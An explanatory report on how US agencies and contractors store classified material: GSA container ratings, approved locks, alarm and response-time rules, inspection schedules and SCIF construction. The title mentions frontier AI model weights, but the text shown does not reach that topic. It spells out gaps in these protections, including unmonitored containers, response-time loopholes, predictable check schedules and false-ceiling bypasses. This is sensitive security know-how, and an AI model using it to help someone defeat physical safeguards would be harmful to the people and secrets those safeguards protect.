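# How the United States stores classified material: approved containers, alarms and response times, and whether the system suits frontier AI model weights

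## Three kinds of entry and what a container rating measures

When nobody is using classified material, US agencies and the private contractors that work for them must normally lock it in an approved safe, filing cabinet or vault, or keep it in an approved room. The material has three levels, which in rising order of sensitivity are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys equipment for much of the federal government, approves the safes and cabinets, known as security containers. It rates a container by how long it resists surreptitious, covert and forced entry. These kinds of entry differ in who would discover the break-in, and when.

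### Who would find out, and when

The definitions come from the federal specifications that manufacturers have to build to. GSA's *Filing Cabinet, Security, Maps and Plans, General Filing, and Storage* (2001), still in force for large-format cabinets, has almost the same wording as GSA's *Filing Cabinet, Legal and Letter Size, Uninsulated, Security* (2000), an earlier revision of the specification for ordinary filing cabinets. A surreptitious entry leaves no trace that the user or a qualified inspector would detect. A covert entry causes damage that the intruder repairs well enough to fool the user but not the inspector. A forced entry leaves damage that is obvious to the user.

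An office learns of a forced entry the next time somebody goes to the cabinet, usually the next working day. It learns of a covert entry when a qualified inspector next examines the container, which could be years later. Inspecting the container will never reveal a surreptitious entry, so the office learns of it from another source or not at all.

GSA defines "entry" as opening the container or making a gap of any size through which material could come out. "Normal use", during which a user might notice damage, means working the lock, opening the drawer or door, putting material in or taking it out, and locking up again. GSA assumes that during normal use the user sees and touches the front and top, sees the sides and back, and never sees the underside. An entry counts as covert if hiding the damage takes new parts or fresh paint. GSA also requires filing cabinets to have a textured outer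 finish, to make an intruder's repairs harder to disguise.

The difference between covert and surreptitious entry therefore depends partly on whether a qualified person examines the safe. If an office never has its safes examined this way, the damage from a covert entry goes unnoticed and the entry is in effect surreptitious.

Grading break-ins by whether they would be discovered makes sense because a secret can be stolen while the paper stays in the drawer. If an intruder photographs a war plan and puts it back, its owners still intend to use it. If they find the drawer torn open, they can change the plan, replace the codes and warn anyone in danger. This rationale is an inference from the ratings, but they fit it closely. A Class 6 container has no forced-entry rating, yet it is suitable for Top Secret material, according to GSA's product sheet *Class 6*. The equivalent sheet for the sturdier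 class, GSA's *Class 5*, also lists controlled drugs, money and precious metals, for which the harm is the loss of the items themselves.

### The ratings

Manufacturers now make two classes of container for classified material, and GSA applies the same units to vault doors and to the locks themselves.

| Equipment | Surreptitious entry | Covert entry | Forced entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 5 container | 20 man-hours | 30 man-minutes | 10 man-minutes |
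| Class 6 container | 20 man-hours | 30 man-minutes | No requirement |
| Class 5-V and 5-B vault doors | 20 man-hours | 30 man-minutes | 10 man-minutes |
| Weapons containers (including Class 5-W) | No rating | No rating | 10 man-minutes |
| FF-L-2740 combination lock | 20 man-hours | 30 man-minutes | Strength test of case and bolt, no time rating |

The container figures come from *Security Filing Cabinets* and the door figures from *GSA Approved Security Vault Doors*, both by the DoD Lock Program, the Pentagon's technical advice service for locks and safes. The "B" in 5-B means the door also resists bullets. Both container classes have shipboard versions, marked with an "S" after the number.

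Weapons containers are rated only against forced entry. GSA's *Cabinet, Security, Weapons Storage* (2007) specifies 10 man-minutes of protection, and under GSA's *AA-F-358J* the label on a Class 5-W cabinet must state that it is not for national security information. A buyer who stored classified documents in one because it was marked "Class 5" and "GSA approved" would have no rated protection against covert or surreptitious entry.

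Resisting forced entry takes more steel. The 2000 specification allows a four-drawer, legal-size Class 5 cabinet to weigh up to 1,214 pounds, about twice the 609-pound limit for its Class 6 counterpart. The Class 5 cabinet adds 10 man-minutes of resistance to forced entry but no extra time against covert or surreptitious entry.

Current ratings do not cover fire or theft of the whole container. Current filing cabinets are uninsulated, whereas the discontinued Classes 1 and 2 offered an hour of fire protection. The rated times measure only how long it takes to open a container, and some containers are light enough for two people to lift. GSA's *Filing Cabinet, Security, Maps and Plans, General Filing and Storage* (2015), an amendment to the large-format specification, requires owners to fasten down any container under 250 pounds as a condition of its approval.

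### What a man-minute counts

A man-minute is one person working for one minute. If a rating is W man-minutes and k people can work at once without getting in each other's way, the elapsed time is W ÷ k minutes. Two people working in parallel use up the 10 man-minutes of a Class 5 container in 5 minutes, 30 man-minutes in 15 minutes, and 20 man-hours in 10 hours.

The multiplication follows from the unit's name, not from GSA's timing rule. The rule only defines working time as the time a test is in progress, minus pauses for safety and rest, and limits the number of people to two. Anyone comparing a container rating with a guard's arrival time should use the shorter figure, because the longer one applies only if the intruder is alone.

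The division also assumes that people can share the work evenly, which often won't be true. A filing cabinet under the 2000 specification is at most about 21 inches wide and typically has one lock with one dial, so a second person may help very little. Dividing 10 man-minutes of work among four people gives two and a half minutes, but GSA never tests with four people, so the rating is no evidence of how long they would take.

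The test favours the attacker. The testers get enough time beforehand to study the design and develop their methods, they may try as many methods as they like, and the cabinet fails if any attempt succeeds within the rated time. The clock starts when they pick up their equipment to approach the cabinet and keeps running while they change or repair tools. A real burglar would seldom be as well prepared as the testers, though a foreign intelligence service that can buy or steal a similar cabinet might be.

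The tool limits are loosest for surreptitious entry and tightest for forced entry. GSA allows up to 150 pounds of tools in two bags for a test, and doesn't limit the type for surreptitious entry. For covert entry, testers may use ordinary commercial power tools within set bounds, but not explosives or the more powerful cutting methods. For forced entry, they may use only unpowered tools. The 10 man-minutes on a Class 5 label therefore measure resistance to forced entry with hand tools. The test doesn't cover a crew that brings power tools and doesn't mind leaving damage, so the rating doesn't predict how long they would take.

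The rating is a minimum, so a cabinet that resisted entry for 11 man-minutes gets the same label as one that resisted for 60. It excludes the time an intruder needs to get into the building, find the right folder, copy it and leave. Testers also use new samples (two, for a large-format cabinet), so the rating is weak evidence of how well a cabinet resists entry after thirty years of use.

The highest figure in the table, 20 man-hours against surreptitious entry, doesn't cover a weekend. An office that closes at six on Friday evening and reopens at eight on Monday morning is empty for 62 hours, about three times as long as the container is rated to resist a single intruder. For Top Secret material, federal rules require an alarm, inspections or other protection in addition to the container.

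### From specification to label

The main specification, AA-F-358, covers filing cabinets. GSA issued the current revision, AA-F-358K, in February 2023. Other specifications cover large-format cabinets (AA-F-363), vault doors (AA-D-600), weapons cabinets (AA-C-2859) and cabinets for computer equipment (AA-C-2786).

A manufacturer first gets GSA's written permission to submit samples. A GSA-designated laboratory then tests them at the manufacturer's expense. The manufacturer may not watch the break-in attempts. If the cabinet fails, the manufacturer may examine the damaged cabinet, but the government decides how much to explain. If it passes, GSA adds the model to a qualified products list, the register of equipment eligible for federal purchase. The DoD Lock Program's *Federal Specifications and Qualified Products Lists (QPL)* shows new editions of the container lists dated 1 April 2026.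 GSA prints a disclaimer on these lists that a listing is not a government endorsement, as in its *Federal Qualified Products List of Products Qualified Under Federal Specification AA-F-363* (2026).

After a model qualifies, government inspectors periodically retest samples from regular production, and GSA undertakes to keep looking for new ways to get in for as long as the model stays qualified. If someone develops a method that works within the limits of the specification, the model comes off the list until the manufacturer has modified it and it has passed again. This is better than a permanent certificate, because a rating becomes less reliable as people learn new ways to get in.

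The drawback is that GSA keeps parts of its testing secret. It reserves the right to test locks against unpublished standards, and reveals special techniques only to suppliers and officials with a need to know. This secrecy is sensible for containers that protect classified material, but it leaves outsiders with no way to check the results. They can read how GSA runs the tests, but have to judge the programme by the few decisions that become public.

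In one such decision, GSA dropped Class 5 cabinets made by Fedsafes from the list in September 2017, after periodic re-evaluations kept producing inconsistent results and the company failed to resolve them, according to a later GSA letter to training organisations (GSA, 2021). But GSA did not withdraw approval from cabinets already in offices. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system, confirmed in an August 2026 notice that they may stay until the end-of-service date for their class (ISOO, 2026). An approved container may therefore be one that GSA would no longer let an agency buy. There may be good reasons for keeping these cabinets in use, such as the cost of replacement or a defect in only some units, but neither the letter nor the notice gives any.

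A metal label on the outside of an approved container reads "General Services Administration Approved Security Container", and a second label on the door or control drawer states the class and the protection times. The lettering is red on containers made since October 1990, blue on cabinets for computers, and green on Class 7, a discontinued filing cabinet that resisted covert entry for only 15 minutes. Since the 2023 revision, the outer label also gives the year of manufacture, according to *The Latest Revision of AA-F-358*, a newsletter from MBA USA, a company that trains safe technicians.

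DoD Lock Program's *Introduction to GSA approved Security Containers* explains that a container that has lost its label is no longer approved, even if nothing else about it has changed. The authorities do not always apply this rule strictly. For some months in 2023 and 2024, the manufacturer A&H shipped cabinets with labels of plastic-reinforced paper instead of metal. DoD Lock Program's *A & H Cabinets GSA-Approved Labels* told owners that the cabinets were still approved and that the company would send new plates.

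GSA also controls how containers are sold. In its purchasing guide, GSA (2026) lists nine manufacturers and forbids resale through other dealers. Once a container has passed from the government to a private owner, it cannot return as approved equipment, even if refurbished, presumably because nobody can vouch for what happened to it in between.

Damage and alteration end approval too. Federal Standard 809 sets out how technicians may open a container whose combination is lost and how they must repair it afterwards. Since 2015, large-format cabinets have carried a warning inside the door that any modification outside that standard voids the approval and requires the owner to remove the GSA label. Ordinary filing cabinets carry the same warning. After a forced opening, staff must protect the contents another way until a GSA-certified inspector has recertified the repaired container. The rating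 covers only the design that testers attacked, so it doesn't cover an improvised repair, even one that looks solid.

### The approved lock

The lock on a container has its own specification. GSA's *Locks, Combination, Electromechanical* (FF-L-2740B, 2011) describes a dial-operated lock with electronics inside, made to protect unattended classified material. Manufacturers have put FF-L-2740 locks on new containers and vault doors for classified material since March 1992, according to DoD Lock Program's *Introduction to Combination Locks*. Owners of older approved containers may keep a working older lock but must replace it with a compliant one when it fails. For weapons containers, DoD Lock Program's *Mechanical Combination Locks* directs owners to fit a mechanical lock instead.

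The combination may have up to four numbers between 0 and 99, and the lock must offer at least a million usable combinations, the number that three numbers give (100 × 100 × 100). An intruder would need to make about 14 attempts a second to try a million combinations in 20 hours, or about 7 a second for an even chance of finding the right one. Guessing is impractical, so most of the security tests concern ways of learning the combination or getting around it. GSA requires the lock to resist for 20 man-hours against manipulation, against radiography, and against analysis of any sounds or signals it gives off.

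Unlike a purely mechanical lock, a lock with electronics has software that somebody could tamper with in the factory or in transit. GSA addresses this risk by controlling the manufacturer, which must hold a Top Secret facility clearance. The manufacturer must submit its circuit diagrams and source code, along with a tool that lets the government check that a finished lock contains the approved software. It then needs written permission to change anything, and it may sell the lock only to the government and to buyers the government has authorised.

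The locks come in two styles. Style 1 generates its own power, has no data port and cannot exchange data with any other device. Style 2 may communicate with outside equipment, for example to record who opened the container and when, but GSA forbids any design that would let that equipment open the lock.

None of this helps if the owner is careless with the combination, for example by storing it on an ordinary phone, where only the phone's own security protects it. In June 2026, ISOO (2026) prohibited using apps to generate, store or translate combinations for locks on classified containers, unless the phone or computer is accredited for information as sensitive as the contents.

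### Reset codes in commercial locks

A public dispute about ordinary safe locks shows what these controls are for. In March 2024 Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon wrote about manufacturer reset codes to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, the federal office that advises American companies about espionage. The maker of an electronic lock can use these codes to help a customer who has lost the combination, but anyone else who obtains the code, by theft or by legal compulsion, can also open the lock. Wyden named two manufacturers, the Chinese-owned SECURAM and the American Sargent & Greenleaf. He complained that the government kept locks with such codes off its own containers but had not warned the public about them.

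In August 2025 the security researchers Mark Omo and James Rowley showed at the hacker conference DEF CON that they could open SECURAM's ProLogic locks without the owner's code. Several brands of safe use these locks. One of the two methods exploited a recovery feature meant for locksmiths.

A lock's brand is not a reliable guide to its security, since Sargent & Greenleaf also makes one of the two locks that GSA lists as replacements for Class 5 and Class 6 equipment. Products from the same maker may have to meet different requirements. Approved locks also need a recovery procedure, because government employees forget combinations. But GSA requires that anyone changing the combination have access to the back of the lock, which is inside the container. Recovery therefore happens only after someone has opened the container, by authorised force if necessary, and the procedure must not reveal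 the old combination. A maker's code that worked from the front of the door would allow surreptitious entry under GSA's definition, because it would leave no trace. The government has the source code and can check it for such a code.

The absence of a conference talk on FF-L-2740B locks is weak evidence that they are sound, because sales restrictions keep most independent researchers away from them. Omo and Rowley could buy the commercial lock and study it for as long as they wished. The stronger evidence is the requirement itself, together with government testers who have the design documents and are told to keep trying to defeat the locks.

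### Black labels: a rating that expired

The GSA label was black and silver until 1990. Many containers with that label are still in use, years after the tests that earned it, and the government is withdrawing their approval in stages.

Their ratings are hard to compare with modern ones because the definition of "surreptitious" entry has changed. Classes 2, 3 and 4 were rated to resist it for 20 minutes and Class 1 for 30, compared with 20 hours today. According to a footnote by the DoD Lock Program, before October 1990 the term included what GSA now calls covert entry. The old figures are therefore closer in kind to today's 30 man-minutes for covert entry.

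In a 2019 letter, Christopher Pollock, who chaired GSA's interagency committee on security equipment, described worn locks, suspensions and drawer stops in the old containers, some of them dangerous to the user. He said the cabinets were never designed for FF-L-2740 locks, so installing them was awkward and could create security problems. He added that buying a new cabinet now cost less than forcing open, repairing and relocking an old one. GSA (2021) presented a phase-out plan to an advisory committee on industrial security in April 2021. The plan came with photographs and listed rusty interiors, outdated steel plate designs without a protective box around the lock, mechanical locks, spare parts that no longer existed and manufacturers that had gone out of business.

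ISOO turned the plan into a rule in June 2021 with Notice 2021-01. The original plan ended all black-label approvals by October 2028. These are the dates as they now stand:

| Black-label equipment | Years of manufacture | Approval ends |
|---|---|---|
| Class 2 filing cabinets | 1954–1970 | 1 October 2024 |
| Class 3 and 4 filing cabinets | 1956–1968 | 1 October 2025 |
| Class 1 filing cabinets | 1968–1982 | 1 October 2028 |
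| Class 5 and 6 filing cabinets | 1968–1989 | 1 October 2028 |
| Class 5 map and plan cabinets | 1963–1989 | 1 October 2028 |
| Class 5 and 6 vault doors | 1963–1989 | 1 October 2035 |

On 31 August 2026, ISOO replaced the earlier notices with Notice 2026-06, which kept this timetable. Its chart omits Classes 2 to 4 because agencies should already have taken them out of service. The notice defines a black-label container as any container with a black label, whatever its date of manufacture, even if it has some features of the later specifications. Owners cannot have one recertified with a red label. Before disposing of one, they must search it for forgotten papers and remove the labels. Once the labels are off, the cabinet may be used as ordinary office furniture.

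The recorded reasons for the withdrawal are wear, old design and a lack of parts. GSA's slides and ISOO's notices do not cite a burglary. The withdrawal is therefore a fairly clear example of a rating becoming unreliable with age. The rating was based on laboratory tests of a new cabinet, and by the 2020s the responsible officials no longer trusted it for the cabinets in use.

The dates depend on budgets as well as the physical condition of the equipment. ISOO (2022), in Notice 2022-03, gave black-label vault doors seven extra years because agencies might have to rebuild the surrounding walls to replace them, and the first deadline had not allowed enough time for such costly and complex work. ISOO did not argue that the doors had aged better than the cabinets. The oldest doors will be 72 years old by October 2035.

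## Alarms, response times and inspections

Federal rules require extra protection, called a supplemental control, for a Top Secret container. This is usually either an employee who checks the container at set intervals or an alarm that brings responders. ISOO (2012) confirmed that the same requirement applies to vaults.

### From sensor to monitoring station

In an intrusion detection system, sensors report to a control unit, which signals a monitoring station over a protected line. An operator there sends responders. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's public *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) describes these systems in detail and governs SCIFs, the rooms accredited for the most restricted intelligence material. NAVFAC Far East (2024), a Navy construction command, still listed that edition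 as current in October 2024. Other classified rooms don't have to meet every detail of it, but agencies may approve a contractor's alarm based on the same intelligence standards.

**Sensors.** Every outer door of a SCIF needs a high-security switch and a motion sensor. The switch must trip before the door opens farther than its own thickness, 1¾ inches for a standard door. Motion sensors cover any interior area an intruder could reasonably enter. Emergency exits stay alarmed around the clock, even while people are working inside. A failed sensor must cause a continuous alarm until someone investigates and corrects the fault.

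Some sensors combine two technologies, such as infrared and microwave. Many commercial models raise an alarm only when both detect an intruder, which reduces false alarms but means an intruder has to evade only one. In a SCIF, each technology must be able to raise the alarm alone.

The federal rule for contractors, *Safeguarding classified information* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), calls for magnetic contacts on outer doors and accessible windows, and for motion detectors along the probable paths from there to the classified material. It also forbids contacts or vibration detectors on the approved container itself. The alarm can therefore detect a person in the room but not an open safe. If an employee forgets to lock the drawer and then arms the system correctly, the alarm won't detect the mistake overnight. Contractors have to catch it with a separate check at the end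 of each working day.

The alarm's control unit is inside the SCIF, and only people cleared for the SCIF may arm or disarm the alarm. The last person out arms it, and the site records who did so. The alarm on the main door may have a delay of up to 30 seconds so that staff can reach the control unit, which may give an intruder who enters through that door the same 30 seconds.

Opening the cover of any part of the system sets off an alarm, whether or not the system is armed. The unit is not allowed to reset itself. After each alarm, a cleared person has to inspect the room and determine the cause before resetting the unit.

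An intruder who could cut the line that carries alarms to the monitoring station, or send a false "all clear" over it, would not need to defeat the sensors. Signals from a SCIF to the station must therefore use encryption certified to federal standards. Sensor cables that run outside the SCIF need either encryption or a metal pipe with permanently sealed joints. Contractors must use a line whose electronics detect tampering and faults or, if they can't get one, send the alarm by two independent routes.

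Some alarm systems run over an ordinary office network, which gives an attacker another way in. The SCIF specification requires sites to protect these systems with barriers such as firewalls and private network connections. If anyone can reprogram a component remotely, the site must also monitor the network continuously for intrusions.

The alarm system needs 24 hours of backup power. Switching to it must not set off an intrusion alarm, but the monitoring station must receive a visible and audible signal that the power source has changed. Twenty-four hours doesn't cover a 62-hour weekend, but if the alarm stops working, cleared staff must occupy the SCIF, or guards must watch the outside continuously, until it works again. A technician must start repairs within four hours of a trouble signal.

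**Monitoring station.** Each alarm must produce both a visible and an audible signal at the main station, according to a Defense Department checklist reproduced on the website STIG Viewer (2024). Under the rules, response time starts at this signal, called the "annunciation."

The operators who monitor alarms are a possible weak point, because an alarm brings no response if the operator ignores it. Those who monitor SCIF alarms must be eligible for a Secret clearance, and those who monitor contractors' alarms must hold one. STIG Viewer's *Intrusion Detection System (IDS) Monitoring Station Personnel* (2025) warns that failing to vet operators can lead to deliberate or accidental access to classified material.

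### UL 2050 and its certificates

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American safety-testing organisation, publishes the main technical standard for these alarms, UL 2050. It covers the equipment, installation and monitoring station, and uses numbered "extents" for the kind of protection an installation gives. The Intelligence Community's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) requires Extent 3 for every SCIF.

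Neither that standard nor the SCIF specification defines Extent 3. The definition is in UL 2050, which UL distributes. Agencies that oversee contractors can get it free. The SCIF specification's requirements for door switches and motion sensors give an outsider a fair idea of the coverage. Extent 5, by contrast, relies on patrolling employees. A contractor may use it only if the overseeing agency approves and accepts that the site has security in depth, meaning surrounding layers of protection that make early detection of an intruder likelier.

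A contractor also needs a certificate for its alarm. The alarm company issues the certificate through a programme run by a federally recognised testing laboratory, which approves the company and inspects a sample of installations from time to time. The certificate therefore means that an approved company vouches for the system, but the laboratory may never have visited the room.

Alarm systems that the government develops and uses exclusively must meet Extent 3 but need no UL certificate. Under the general rule for classified material, eCFR's *Storage*, a system that the government installs or maintains needs approval only from the agency head. SCIFs accredited before the 2010 standards may keep their existing alarms until their next accreditation.

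### False alarms and tests

The SCIF specification allows one false alarm per 30 days for each partition (a separately controlled part of the system). An alarm counts as false if there was no confirmed intrusion and the cause was the environment, faulty equipment or an electrical disturbance. Alarms that employees trip by mistake don't count. If a partition exceeds the limit, the site must find and fix the cause.

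The limit matters because guards who keep finding nothing are likely to respond more slowly or look less carefully. But it applies to each partition separately, so a guard force covering 20 partitions, each at its limit, gets a false alarm every 36 hours on average.

Staff test the system before it goes into use and every six months afterwards. To test a motion sensor, someone takes four steps of about 30 inches each, at one step a second, then pauses for three to five seconds. They repeat this throughout the room from different directions. The sensor passes if at least three out of every four trials set off the alarm.

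This standard is modest, because a sensor can miss one trial in four and still pass. In each trial, the tester walks about ten feet at 1.7 miles per hour. A real intruder would usually have to walk several times that distance, so the chance of detection over the whole route should be higher. But the test is little evidence of whether a sensor would detect someone who moves much slower than walking pace or knows where the gaps in coverage are. Testers check the tamper switches only at installation, unless the official who accredits the SCIF asks for more checks.

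### What response time measures

The storage rule requires responders to arrive within 5, 15 or 30 minutes "of the alarm annunciation", depending on the classification and the form of storage. The time is counted from when the alarm shows at the monitoring station.

An intruder has more time than this. Let D be the time between the start of the break-in and the annunciation, R the response time, and S the time the responders need after arriving to find and stop the intruder. The intruder's total is then:

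T = D + R + S

The rule limits only R. Suppose an intruder uses the full 30-second delay at the main door, the guards take 15 minutes to arrive, and they need another five minutes to get inside and reach the right room. The intruder has had 20½ minutes, and the response was on time. (The five minutes is an illustration, since the rule gives no figure for S.)

Engineers often measure response time from a slightly earlier point. An older Defense Department design manual, Unified Facilities Criteria's *Intrusion Detection System* (2006), measures it from when the system detects the intruder. The difference should be seconds if the system is working, because a SCIF alarm has to transmit immediately. The current manual, Unified Facilities Criteria's *Electronic Security Systems* (2025), still treats latency as a separate design question, alongside annunciation and alarm assessment.

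The larger part of D is the time before any sensor reacts. An intruder might spend an hour cutting through a wall before reaching a space that a motion sensor covers, and that hour does not count toward the response time. If no sensor ever reacts, no response time is recorded, so a site can have a perfect record of response times and still have missed a break-in.

S is uncertain for a different reason. The storage rule doesn't specify where responders must be to have "arrived", or require that they be able to enter. On a literal reading, the response time ends when a guard reaches the front door of a large building, even if the intruder is several floors up.

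For contractors, the limit is also less strict than it looks. Only 80 percent of responses have to be on time, so a site with 12 alarms in a year complies even if the guards are late for two of them, however late they are. Where traffic or distance makes the Top Secret limit unworkable, the overseeing agency may authorise up to 30 minutes, which then appears on the alarm certificate. Nearly all alarms are presumably false, so the percentage mostly measures how quickly guards respond to false alarms, and they could be slower to reach a real intruder who picks a night when the roads are bad.

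### Who responds, and what they do on arrival

At a SCIF, responders must treat every alarm as an unauthorised entry until it is resolved. The response force secures the SCIF under a written agreement and waits for a person with the right intelligence clearance. That person must arrive within 60 minutes of the alarm, the UL 2050 limit, unless the accrediting official has approved a different time. They inspect the inside, try to find the probable cause and reset the system before the guards leave. The guards may arrive in 15 minutes, but the first person allowed to examine the room may take an hour.

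Contractors have a wider choice of responders:

| Who responds | When the rule allows it | Clearance |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor's own or subcontracted guards, sent by a monitoring station that a government contractor runs | As a standard arrangement | Secret |
| Guards sent by a commercial station | As a standard arrangement | Needed only if they have keys or authority to reach the classified material |
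| Local police | With the overseeing agency's approval and a written assurance that they can arrive in time | The rule sets none |
| The contractor's cleared employees alone | In exceptional cases, when no guard or police response is available | Cleared |

Where police both monitor and respond to the alarm, a representative of the contractor must also go to the site at once.

The responders' first duty is to find out whether anyone has broken in. Under the rule, they must also help catch the intruder "if possible". If the alarm resets within a reasonable time and they see no damage, nobody has to go inside, and the team may consist entirely of uncleared guards. If the alarm doesn't reset and there is damage, a cleared team must come, and the uncleared guards must stay until it relieves them.

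This procedure works best against forced entry, which leaves obvious damage. It is weak against an intruder who picks the lock or copies a key. If that person closes the door and the alarm resets, an uncleared guard looking from outside will see an undamaged room. A SCIF is better protected against such an intruder because its alarm cannot reset until a cleared person has looked inside.

As a partial safeguard, the contractor rule requires uncleared guards from a commercial station to stay after an alarm until a cleared company representative arrives, or for at least an hour if nobody comes. If the representative hasn't come within that hour, the station must report the incident to the overseeing agency by the end of the next business day, naming the company and the person it contacted. A report is due by the same deadline when a cleared team fails to reach a damaged site within an hour.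 If the guards take 15 minutes to arrive, the representative can therefore arrive 75 minutes after the alarm without triggering a report.

The rule doesn't require a separate report when guards arrive late once. The station must log when it received the alarm, when it dispatched the guards and when they arrived, and keep the log for 12 months. The agency would therefore find a pattern of lateness mainly by reading the logs. A contractor whose guards regularly can't meet the limit needs the agency's authorisation for a longer one.

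### Inspection instead of an alarm

Under the storage rule, an employee with at least a Secret clearance may inspect a Top Secret container every two hours in place of an alarm. For Secret material, the interval is four hours when the rule requires a supplemental control. Over a 62-hour weekend, that means about 30 checks for Top Secret and 15 for Secret.

The person making the rounds will notice an open drawer, a drilled lock or a forced door. Inspections are better than alarms at catching a drawer accidentally left unlocked, because no sensor monitors the container. But they find a break-in only after it has happened, and if an intruder forces a container at a random time, the damage goes unnoticed for an average of one hour with checks every two hours, or two hours with checks every four.

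A covert entry is harder to catch because the rule requires checkers to have a clearance but doesn't require training in examining safes. Once the intruder has repaired the damage and left, the checker will probably see a normal container, so the checks help only if one happens while the intruder is at work. If the intruder starts at a random time, the chance of that is the length of the entry divided by the time between checks. A 30-minute entry therefore has a one-in-four chance of being interrupted with two-hour checks, and one in eight with four-hour checks. An intruder who knows the schedule can start just after one check and finish before the next.

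Checks are more effective against slow methods. A lone intruder who needs 20 hours for a surreptitious entry would have to spread the work over at least ten two-hour gaps between checks, and clear away every tool and trace before each one.

The Defense Department limits the use of checks more than the general rule does. Its June 2026 checklist, in STIG Viewer's *Information Security (INFOSEC)* (2026), covers secure rooms that hold classified computer equipment, including equipment for SIPRNet, the department's Secret-level network. Checks may replace an alarm in these rooms only if a valid risk assessment supports the choice and a senior security official has found in writing that the room has security in depth. The assessment must weigh the threat and the room's vulnerabilities against the money saved on alarms and the cost of extra staff.

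The department also says the checker must check every door, window and opening larger than 96 square inches, and walk around the whole perimeter where space allows. The checker records the result, and the site should keep the record for at least 90 days, or indefinitely if the checker found a problem. The department calls these "random checks" and allows at most four hours between them, so a site can vary the times to keep an intruder from planning around them. All the listed steps concern the room's outer surfaces, though, so a checker could miss a quiet intruder inside a locked room.

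The department prefers alarms because they detect an intrusion immediately and allow an immediate response, according to the companion entry on alarms in STIG Viewer. The entry requires a risk assessment before a site installs an alarm, as is also required for checks, so that requirement alone is no reason to choose one over the other. A room with no alarm, no valid programme of checks and no continuous occupation is a Category I finding, the most serious kind, while an alarm without the supporting paperwork is Category II.

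## Rooms that replace containers: open storage, SCIFs and security in depth

Some classified material can't go into a cabinet at night. A defence contractor may have a half-built weapon on a workbench, or computers that process classified data while nobody is there. In such cases, federal rules let an agency approve the room for storage instead of a container. The construction rules for the room are much looser than GSA's tests of a steel cabinet.

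### Kinds of room

In open storage, staff may leave classified material on desks and shelves when they go home. In closed storage, they must lock all of it in GSA-approved containers whenever it isn't in use, and the Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023) includes equipment in this rule. A continuous-operation room is staffed 24 hours a day, seven days a week. Material there may stay out or go into containers, depending on local procedures, according to Cofer and Rau's Navy briefing, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) and Special Access Program Facilities (SAPF)* (2022). People may use classified material in a secure working area but may not store it there.

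A vault is a room built with reinforced concrete or steel on all six sides and a rated door. The general federal rule allows Top Secret material to be stored in a vault built to Federal Standard 832 instead of in an approved container or an open storage area.

Open storage falls under two sets of rules. The general rules cover Confidential, Secret and Top Secret material. Material from sensitive intelligence sources or methods must be kept in a SCIF, which an agency can accredit for open or closed storage. Fisher (2026), a security manager at Honeywell Aerospace, puts the number of secure areas in American industry at over ten thousand in *Modernizing the Secure Area*. The most common kind is the Defense Department's open storage area, which follows the general rules.

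### The minimum open storage area

Section 2001.53 of the federal rules, in eCFR's *Safeguarding*, sets these minimum standards:

| Part of the room | Minimum construction | Rated time |
|---|---|---|
| Walls, floor and ceiling | Permanent, attached to each other, and built so that a break-in leaves visible evidence | None |
| Doors | Wood, metal or other solid material | None |
| Entrance lock | Built-in, GSA-approved combination lock | 20 man-hours against surreptitious entry, for a current lock |
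| Other doors' fastenings | Deadbolt or rigid bar on the inside, or another approved method | None |
| Vents and ducts over 96 square inches and over 6 inches in their smallest dimension | Bars, metal grilles, metal sound baffles or an alarm | None |
| Windows within 18 feet of the ground | Protection from forced entry, but no stronger than the adjoining walls | None |

Only the lock is rated for how long it resists attack, and for Secret and Confidential rooms an agency head may authorise a different lock in special circumstances. Windows need be no stronger than the walls, for which the rule sets no minimum strength. Inside a controlled compound, a ground-floor window needs no forced-entry protection if it is sealed or locked from inside and an alarm covers it.

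An opening 8 inches by 12 has an area of 96 square inches, the limit under the rule. The rule doesn't include a reason for the limit, which is presumably meant to keep a person from crawling through. An arm or a camera could still fit through a smaller opening.

An intruder who doesn't mind leaving a hole can bypass the lock by sawing through the wall. The rule allows a wall that can be cut this way, as long as it would show "visual evidence of unauthorized penetration". That requirement makes a surreptitious entry difficult but hardly slows a forced one. The Defense Department's checklist, as reproduced by STIG Viewer, calls for regular perimeter checks because any wall can be breached.

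Inspectors can check only the parts of a wall they can see. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which approves these rooms at defence contractors, does not require the walls to run from the structural floor to the structural ceiling (DCSA, 2025). If the room has a false ceiling or a raised floor, the contractor must adopt procedures to ensure that it stays intact. Otherwise, an intruder could lift a ceiling tile in the corridor, climb over the wall and put the tile back.

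### Which SCIF rules are in force

SCIF walls must reach the structural floor and ceiling. The Intelligence Community's 2010 standard sets out the principles for SCIFs, and the technical specification from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center gives the designs. The latest public version of the specification appears to be 1.5.1, from July 2021. The Defense Department based its 2023 criteria on that version and committed to following any newer one.

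Accounts of what changed in 2025 differ. Fisher describes a January 2025 memorandum from the Director of National Intelligence that requires every SCIF in the country to meet the existing directive by the end of 2028. *Leasing SCIF Space*, by the Holland & Knight lawyers Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025), describes a rewrite of the directive itself, the largest in 15 years, with new requirements for shielding against electronic emissions.

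Fisher's version fits well with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), which let existing SCIFs keep their old standards until their next accreditation. A firm deadline would therefore force expensive rebuilding even if no standard had changed. Both accounts may also be partly right, if agencies received new technical requirements that the public hasn't seen. The wall designs below come from the public specification.

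### Three walls and a vault

Wall A, the standard wall, is three layers of ⅝-inch plasterboard on ordinary studs, one layer outside and two inside, with sound-absorbing fill between. It is about 5½ inches thick, mostly studs and fill. The specification calls it an acoustic wall, and its main purpose is to keep speech in. At the standard sound rating, someone outside can faintly hear loud speech but can't understand it. The Department of Defense's SCIF criteria add that this protects against accidental overhearing but not deliberate bugging.

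Wall B adds expanded metal, a mesh made by slitting and stretching sheet steel. Builders fasten it to the inner side of the studs every six inches. Wall C instead uses plywood at least half an inch thick, glued and screwed to the studs. Cofer and Rau say project teams sometimes prefer plywood as a defence against surreptitious entry. They don't explain why, but a glued sheet is probably harder to remove and replace without a trace.

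All three walls are "suggested" designs, and an existing brick or concrete wall can serve if it is at least as strong. Builders must finish and paint the whole wall, including the part above a false ceiling, where a patched hole might otherwise go unnoticed. Vents larger than the 96-square-inch limit need an access port for inspecting the bars inside.

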